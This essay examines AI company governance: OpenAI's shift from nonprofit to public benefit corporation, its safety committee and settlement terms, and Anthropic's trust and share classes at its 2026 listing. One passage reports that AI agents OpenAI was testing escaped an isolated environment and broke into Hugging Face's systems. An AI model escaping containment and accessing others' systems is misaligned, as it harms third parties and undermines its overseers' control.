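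A cap on payouts can also turn investors against a worthwhile safety measure. Weiss imagines two shareholders who each own half of a company worth $100 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. On average, the feature adds $2.5 million to the uncapped shareholder's half. The other shareholder's payout is capped at $50 million, so the feature costs that shareholder $2.5 million on average, because they would bear half of the loss but couldn't share in the gain.

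That result depends on a safety feature that makes the company's value less predictable. Many safety measures should make it more predictable by preventing rare disasters, and a capped shareholder would have more reason than an uncapped one to support them. Weiss's example therefore shows only that a cap can harm safety, and the effect depends on the safety measure.

Weiss thinks the choice of legal form matters least. Directors of an ordinary corporation can spend money on safety if they believe accidents are bad for business, and courts rarely overrule them. A company can also give mission guardians vetoes without becoming a public benefit corporation.

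### Bargaining power and weak locks

These structures also have drawbacks. Investors who can't force a sale may pay less for their shares, founders may work less hard for a company that outsiders can take from them, and employees may prefer a rival whose shares have no cap. Weiss expects only startups with rare bargaining power to handle these drawbacks easily. Anthropic's first three large rounds raised about 11, 25 and 18 times the median for rounds at the same stage. Few founders could make unusual demands and still attract that much money, so the survival of Anthropic's structure is a poor guide to what would happen at a typical AI startup.

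One reply is that even if determined investors can overcome a governance structure, it may still slow them down and make them act in public. OpenAI's reorganization gives this some support. In late 2024 the company proposed to replace its nonprofit's control of the business with a shareholding. AI researchers and former employees objected, critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and Musk was already suing. The critics were defending the nonprofit's control, which a company without a nonprofit parent would not have had. In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, though it reportedly still meant to remove the caps on profits.

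The example is less encouraging for PBCs. State attorneys general oversee nonprofits, though they seldom act. They have no similar duty to protect a PBC's purpose. Only shareholders can defend that purpose, so it has little protection when they want to remove it.

Trusts and charter purposes can also mislead if they rarely constrain the company. In a summary for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, Weiss suggests that such structures may work better as public relations than as constraints. If regulators watch a company less closely because it has a weak one, the public could be worse off than if it had none.

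Weiss offers arguments about these drawbacks and benefits but doesn't measure them, so weighing them is a matter of judgment. For a company that investors are competing to fund, a weak lock probably does little harm, and the delay it causes could be valuable. An ordinary startup may suffer real harm from one and then lose it in the next round. A company's bargaining power can also fade, as it did at OpenAI, where investors pressed harder for changes as the company needed more money. Founders who want a lock to last should therefore adopt it while they have the stronger bargaining position, and give the power to remove it to someone who doesn't depend on the next round.

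## OpenAI: from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, outside investors' control, before it had any investors. They announced the research company on 11 December 2015, explaining that research without financial obligations could concentrate on benefiting people (OpenAI, 2015). Nine funders, including Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud computing business, committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

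They also pledged that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The certificate of incorporation was worded more loosely. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, it committed the company to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left the directors to decide when the commitment applied.

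The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, posted a copy of the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". OpenAI may have edited the page later, or two versions may have circulated from the start. Either way, a company's current website is not a reliable guide to what its founders promised.

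### The Charter and the capped-profit company

Donations soon fell short of what the research needed. OpenAI was competing with laboratories inside large cloud computing companies, which didn't have to pay market rates for server time, as Fortune (2019) reported. Musk, the largest initial donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. OpenAI said he left because Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest.

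The donors had only pledged the $1 billion that Fortune called an endowment. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million. If none of the other eight funders gave more than he did, the nine gave at most $342 million in total.

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had not yet taken a large outside investment, so the Charter counts as a founding-stage choice.

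The Charter narrowed the openness pledge. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it now expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Secrecy also has commercial value, and we can't tell from the wording how much that mattered. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and now calls this "a misplaced worry".

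OpenAI's most unusual promise in the Charter is to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The Charter gives nobody outside the company a say in whether a rival qualifies or a way to enforce the promise.

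In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership so that it could sell equity. The nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

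Employees moved from the nonprofit to the new for-profit entities and received equity. The nonprofit formally kept control, but the staff now had a financial interest that the original nonprofit would not have given them.

Microsoft became the largest outside backer. It had invested more than $13 billion by 2025 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. About $10 billion of the investment came within a few months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. OpenAI continued to cite its early commitments during this period. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the promise to help a rival and the cap on returns as safeguards against a reckless race.

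### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, using its most important power. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who was not at the meeting. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and that this made it harder for the board to do its job.

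The directors had wide legal freedom to do this because OpenAI's investors held no shares in the nonprofit and could not vote them out. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation.

In Fan and Nguyen's account, Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned the same day. By 18 November, news outlets were reporting that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 19 November the board instead named Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. The next day, Microsoft announced that the two would lead a new AI laboratory there.

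Nearly all the staff then signed the letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman. They demanded that the board reinstate both men, appoint two new lead independent directors and resign. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd as the new directors. By 22 November Altman and Brockman were back in their jobs. Taylor chaired a new board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

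The board still had the legal authority to refuse to give in, but it would then have controlled a laboratory with few researchers left. The directors obtained one concession, which kept Altman and Brockman off the new board, but Altman later rejoined it.

Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal. OpenAI announced this conclusion after most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone, and people still disagree about what happened. The episode is often told as a defeat of safety by profit, and one source quoted in the press at the time described a split in which Altman and Brockman favored commercialization while Sutskever and his allies favored the nonprofit mission.

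November 2023 tested the board's power over management, and that power failed. The board had held the power to dismiss Altman on paper for eight years, but using it changed who ran the company for only five days. If the review is right, the episode did not directly test whether OpenAI would give up money for safety. But a board that believes its chief executive is withholding information can't reliably judge safety or anything else, so its ability to remove him matters even when the immediate dispute is about trust.

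### The plan to end nonprofit control

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, reports emerged in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit board and receive billions of dollars in equity. OpenAI later argued that it had to restructure and a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), agrees that nonprofit status had made it difficult to raise capital and pay employees in equity.

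After public opposition, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It still needed Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware to agree to the restructuring. OpenAI and Microsoft reached provisional terms in September 2025, and the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in late October.

After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth around $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers, but OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

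The restructuring abolished the profit caps. Microsoft's stake was worth about ten times what it had invested, so a cap anywhere near 100 times would not yet have limited its return. Caps mattered more to new investors, who would be paying for future gains. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake instead of the right to everything above the caps. It has more to spend now as a result, but it would receive a smaller share if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which is the outcome OpenAI had designed the caps for.

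### The terms of the 2025 settlement

The Foundation holds a 26% stake in the company but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. It does not call the removal power "sole", which leaves open whether other shareholders could also remove a director.

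The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit purpose, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create other shares that carry votes in board elections. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

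The settlement is stricter on safety than the balancing rule that normally applies to a PBC. When safety or security is at stake, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release, even when the model meets the thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but can't be a member of it. The memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee already had, and refers to a September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. The settlement strengthened this power by requiring OpenAI to notify the attorney general before materially changing it.

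The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents these terms as concessions won through extensive negotiation, but they have two weaknesses. The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares at any time. For the most serious changes, such as a change of control or a new mission, the memorandum requires 21 days' notice to California but not the state's consent. The attorney general could still go to court, but would have to act quickly.

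The settlement also requires the company to publish the 2018 Charter, but it is less clear whether OpenAI intends to honor everything in it. Altman's statement of principles, published in April 2026, omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival. In it, Altman says only that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before continuing its work. Euronews (2026) read this as OpenAI dropping the promise.

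But the promise formally persists. The Charter on OpenAI's website still included it in September 2026, and Altman's post doesn't revoke it. Nobody has yet seen the promise tested, and OpenAI could avoid a test by deciding that no rival meets the conditions.

Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of the word "safely" to the restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) uses the nonprofit's tax filings to show that, in its filing for 2024, the nonprofit cut a longer statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

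That sentence nearly matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also omits "safely", although the Charter promises elsewhere to build safe AGI. So the shorter filing is weak evidence of a new retreat from safety. It does show that a company can use several versions of its mission at once, which makes it hard to establish when the mission changed.

### Does the nonprofit still control the business?

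OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's governance arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." Independent experts are more reserved but think it grants real powers. Bartlett expects a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

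The best evidence that the committee affects decisions is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), written by lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, accepts this as evidence that the committee's power is real.

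Kolter's testimony doesn't establish how much the delays cost OpenAI. We don't know which models they affected, how long they lasted or whether a competitor gained from them. Postponing a minor model by a week would show that the committee has some influence, but not whether OpenAI would give up a large profit.

The main objection is that the Foundation and the company have largely the same directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board by October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the settlement. If the Foundation needs a simple majority of six to replace the company's directors, at least four of those votes would have to come from people on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but this does not reduce the overlap.

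The Foundation's wealth gives it a further reason to hesitate before delaying a release. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a delay lowered the value of the company by 10%, the Foundation's equity would fall by about $14 billion, more than 300 times the $41 million it awarded in grants in 2025. Its directors could sincerely believe that protecting the share price would do more good than a delay.

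The rule that only the mission counts on safety questions is meant to exclude this reasoning. But neither the company's charter nor the memorandum defines which decisions concern safety and security, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public. Classifying a question as commercial could therefore exempt it from the rule, much as labeling new models "updates" let managers at the invented company Halden AI avoid a vote.

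Critics also point to some directors' personal business interests. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a pattern of self-dealing and cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held equity. *Not For Private Gain* adds that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A business connection does not prove that a director made a bad decision. These connections matter partly because OpenAI's 2019 rules limited how many directors could hold a stake in the partnership and stopped those who did from voting on conflicts, while the 2025 memorandum has no equivalent limit for the Foundation's directors. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but it lets that board judge who is independent.

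In July 2026 the committee faced a more serious problem than a routine release when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

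The incident happened during testing, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented it. The committee's broader right to approve safety decisions might have prevented it, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The Foundation also had no publicly known staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so oversight fell to part-time directors who depend on management for much of their information.

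Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the settlement's terms in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on 5 and presumed it compliant on 8 more because it had found no sign of noncompliance. It rated 3 as potentially noncompliant and the remaining 4 as partial, uncertain or not yet due. Even critics could confirm or dispute only part of the arrangement from public information. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on progress toward its mission, which the settlement also requires.

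### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation

The settlement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition among Delaware's terms. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with human intentions and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also joined the safety committee and became a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

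Christiano is an unusually independent choice. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned that rapid AI development could cause an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not reducing this risk to an acceptable level. He also understands the technology, which partly answers Weiss's worry that outside guardians know less than the people they oversee.

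*OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment as the bare minimum, made under pressure after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI made the appointment seven weeks after disclosing the incident and about seven weeks before the settlement's late-October deadline. The incident could explain the timing or the choice of person, but not why the position existed, because the settlement required it anyway. Without the attorneys general, OpenAI might not have had a second independent seat to fill.

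One appointment does little to change the balance of votes on the Foundation's board, where Christiano and Kolter could be outvoted nine to two. They may have more influence on the safety committee, where they can ask for evidence and, with enough support from other members, delay a release. The whole board used its power to remove Altman in 2023 but couldn't make the decision last. The committee's narrower power may be easier to use because delaying a model threatens fewer people's jobs and investments.

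### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by commercializing its technology with Microsoft. By then he owned a competing AI company, so he had a commercial interest in the result as well as a donor's. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

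The jury answered only questions about timing, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal on that ground, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. OpenAI argued in its defense that any harm had happened before those dates. All three fall before ChatGPT's launch and the $10 billion investment that followed. This makes gradual change hard to challenge in court, because someone who sues at the first small step may have little harm to show, but the deadline may pass before the consequences are obvious.

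The lawsuit still made OpenAI's governance more visible. Kolter's account of the two delays and details of directors' business interests came out in court. Even a failed lawsuit can therefore give a founding choice some protection, because the company has to explain under oath how its structure works.

Three weeks after the verdict, on 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a stock market listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had not decided on the timing. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that OpenAI was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner.

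If the Class N shares keep their present rights, the public will be able to buy most of OpenAI but not elect its directors. Bracy's coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose the risks of this arrangement before any listing. Investors may accept it, offer less for the shares, or press the Foundation to weaken its rights. The Foundation's board would have to approve any such change, and most of its members also serve on the board of the company that wants to raise the money.

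Some of OpenAI's early choices have lasted better than others. Several of the pressures in the table are inferences from timing and circumstances, because OpenAI has not always explained its reasons.

| Choice | Date | Present status | Pressure that changed it | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit form and control | 2015 | Amended in 2019 and 2025; the Foundation controls a for-profit company through Class N shares | Cost of computing; need to offer equity to investors and staff | Former employees, outside researchers, campaign groups, Musk and two attorneys general |
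| Pledge to publish research and share patents | 2015 | Narrowed in 2018 | Safety and security concerns, by OpenAI's account; probably also competition | No organized resistance known from the time |
| Board's power to dismiss the chief executive | 2015 | Used in 2023 and reversed within five days | Staff threatening to leave, investors and Microsoft | The directors who dismissed Altman, briefly |
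| Promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it | 2018 | Still published but untested; absent from Altman's 2026 principles | Probably competition and OpenAI's commercial growth | Attorneys general, who required publication of the Charter; campaign groups |
| Cap on investors' returns | 2019 | Abandoned in 2025 | Need to raise money on more conventional terms | Critics of the restructuring |
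| Limits on directors' financial stakes and votes | 2019 | No equivalent for Foundation directors in the 2025 memorandum | Unclear | Campaign groups concerned about conflicts of interest |
| Safety committee's power to halt releases (later addition) | 2024 | Strengthened in 2025; the committee has formally requested two delays | Attorneys general's review | Nobody, according to Kolter's testimony about the delays |

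## Anthropic: from public benefit charter to stock market listing

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is the only part of its present governance that dates from its founding. It has survived every funding round since 2021 and the stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board only in February 2026. The founders' controlling share was created at the listing. The rules that now determine who chooses Anthropic's directors were therefore less than a year old when the company went public.

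The trust is harder to classify than these dates suggest. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it had been developing the trust since the company began. If so, the founders had the idea at the founding stage and took two years to carry it out. But until 2023 they could have dropped the plan without breaking any rule or asking anyone's consent, so the trust is better treated as a later addition. Its drafters were also cautious about it. Their article, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

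### The trust's brief majority

The trust gained a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but kept it for at most seven weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in October. Kingston answered "Kinda" when reviewing whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

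For more than four months, the board was split three to three and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. Anthropic prepared its listing during those months, and in September it asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports. A seventh director might have changed nothing, but the trust had the power to fill the seat and left it empty while the company redesigned its system of control.

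One change before the listing did strengthen the trust. An earlier charter had required extra approval for certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement, either from 61% of the directors or from the director elected by preferred shareholders. Since 61% of seven is 4.27, the trust's four directors would have needed a fifth vote or the consent of the investors' director. The September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, although loops thought a separate agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

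### Five classes of stock

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026 and published the filing on 26 October. When the offering closed on 20 November, the company had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion in shares privately. The listing made Anthropic by far the most valuable public benefit corporation, with an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

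The prospectus divides ownership and control among five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | Share 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Does not convert |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No | Ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days |
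| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | Holders lose it if they join a competitor |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Class T does not vote on these matters, so adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1% would be a mistake.

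The founders' Class F share separates control from ownership almost completely. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. On those figures, each co-founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic and the seven together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so doesn't reduce their say over the Class F share.

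The Information noted in August, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. The share gives that power to only part of the original team. Dina (2026) points out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder.

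### Who decides a proposal, a board seat or a change of purpose

Suppose a pension fund that owns Anthropic shares proposes that the company publish its safety test results before each release, and every public shareholder votes in favor. The proposal still fails if four of the seven co-founders decide to vote the Class F share against it. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...".

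Public shareholders can decide the outcome if the co-founders are deadlocked. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that when a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 55% of Class A votes favor a proposal, 55% of Class F votes also count in favor, and the proposal passes.

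As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the vote. A majority of seven members is four, but the share remains in effect with three members, when a majority is two. If those two had given away 80% of their present holdings, they would together own about 0.6% of the company and could still decide every ordinary shareholder vote.

Neither the founders' share nor publicly held shares carry a vote on the trust's four board seats. The trustees choose those directors and can generally remove them, although one of the four seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner. If someone other than the trustees must give that approval, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors and needs that party's agreement on the fourth to fill a majority of the board.

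Even with all four seats filled, the trust's influence over a particular product is indirect. According to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't hold back a model or rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that Anthropic revised in 2026. They could advise the company, or choose directors who would act. Those directors would have to win a vote, and if the other three directors opposed them, all four would have to vote together. At OpenAI, by contrast, the safety committee can halt a release on its own.

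The trust may have other ways to intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block major decisions. In the pre-listing charter, loops found only a right to advance notice, for example if Anthropic planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to act through their directors.

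The later layers give the founding choice itself the most protection. Because Delaware's default rule requires both a board proposal and a majority vote, investors alone can't remove the public benefit, and neither can the founders if the trust's directors refuse to propose it. But if those directors and the founders agreed, the default rule would let them remove it even if every public shareholder objected. Only a stricter charter term or a vote for another class of stock would stop them.

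### Changing the trust itself

The trust's terms have always allowed others to override it. In 2023 its drafters described three ways to amend them. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also act without the trustees, which the drafters presented as a failsafe for investors. The required supermajority would increase over time because the drafters expected the need for commitment to grow as the technology became more powerful.

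To critics, the failsafe was the main weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's model above OpenAI's. The key difference was that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. This power can seem a strength or a weakness, depending on whether one worries more about unaccountable trustees or about investors.

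The charter in force in September 2026 contained no such override. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders consented. Loops therefore concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private.

The founders' voting share may let them block the shareholder supermajority vote designed to protect investors from the trustees. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated fact check of an older charter, gives a threshold of 85% of the voting power. If that threshold still applies and the Class F votes count toward it, public shareholders, who have at most 49.9% of the votes, could not reach it without the founders. Even with the founders' support, a change would need another 34.9% of the total vote, or about 70%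 of the Class A votes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as going further, so that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts and can overrule the trust together with the employees. Other accounts of the Class E stock are consistent with this reading but don't confirm it. Popular AI says employees vote on specified protections, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that their stock would supply tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

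The trustees' independence depends on the rule's exact wording. They would have little if a bare majority of employees could join the founders in abolishing the trust. The trust would be much safer if the rule required near-unanimity or covered only a few kinds of decision. Until a dispute arises, Mowshowitz's reading is a strong reason to doubt that the trust has the final say, but it doesn't show how easily the founders could override the trust.

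If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has moved the power to override the trust from people outside the company to people inside it. When announcing a new trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Several of the people the trust is meant to check would hold half of the power to overrule it. They would also have a large influence over which employees hold the other half, because they run the company that hires them.

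Employees might still refuse if they joined for the mission and see the trust as part of it, though their other shares give them a reason to favor growth. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to get their way against the board, whereas Anthropic's employees could back their managers by voting, without any personal sacrifice.

### Investors without votes, suppliers with contracts

Anthropic is unusually well insulated from its shareholders. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares, but neither had a general vote. The seven private buyers also received only Class N stock.

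Some of this protection will continue after the founders leave. Once the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of it at a time. According to the Reuters report, the prospectus also says that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if the Class T share were lost. The purpose set in 2021 would therefore outlast the structures that now protect it.

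Investors accepted these terms on a large scale. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit purpose could lead some of them to discount the stock. The underwriters nevertheless sold all the extra shares available to them, and the price closed at $88.91 on the second day. Investors might still have paid more for a conventional company, but the sale shows that an unusual structure need not prevent a company from raising money when demand for its shares is strong enough.

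Several companies without votes can still put pressure on Anthropic because they supply the chips and computing power it needs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts filed with the prospectus. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the public version of the contract.

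Under these terms, if Anthropic held back a major model for six months out of caution, it might miss a revenue target and lose access to money it had planned to spend. This could happen without anyone at Google voting against the delay or even asking about it. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

The listing eased this dependence for a time. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, compared with about $70.7 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Google's purchase also turned about $10 billion of conditional funding into cash that Anthropic can spend without further conditions. But Anthropic's commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion. Under resource dependence theory, pressure on its governance would be strongest when its cash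 runs low, which could be years after the listing.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose one another by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. No shareholder, employee or public body elects them. This protects the trust from investors, but if the trustees became careless or too friendly with management, outsiders would have no clear way to replace them.

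The trust is only three years old, and its continuity has been poor. Four of the five original trustees left before the listing put it under public scrutiny, and by October 2026 only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was not among the trustees Lichtenberg listed nine months later. One of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

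The current trustees are distinguished, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Besides Shah, they are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety research, left the trust in April 2024 and now helps oversee OpenAI.

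In Weiss's terms, the trustees have more policy skill than technical skill. That may suit their main job, which is choosing directors. But the directors they have chosen for the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, so the board could share any gap in the trustees' technical knowledge. Both bodies would then rely heavily on Anthropic's managers to explain what a dangerous test result means.

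The trustees may be slow or badly informed, but they have one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose endowment would shrink if a delay lowered OpenAI's value. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, and the trust's share carries no claim on profits.

Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that an independent committee must nominate directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives management a chance to object but not a veto.

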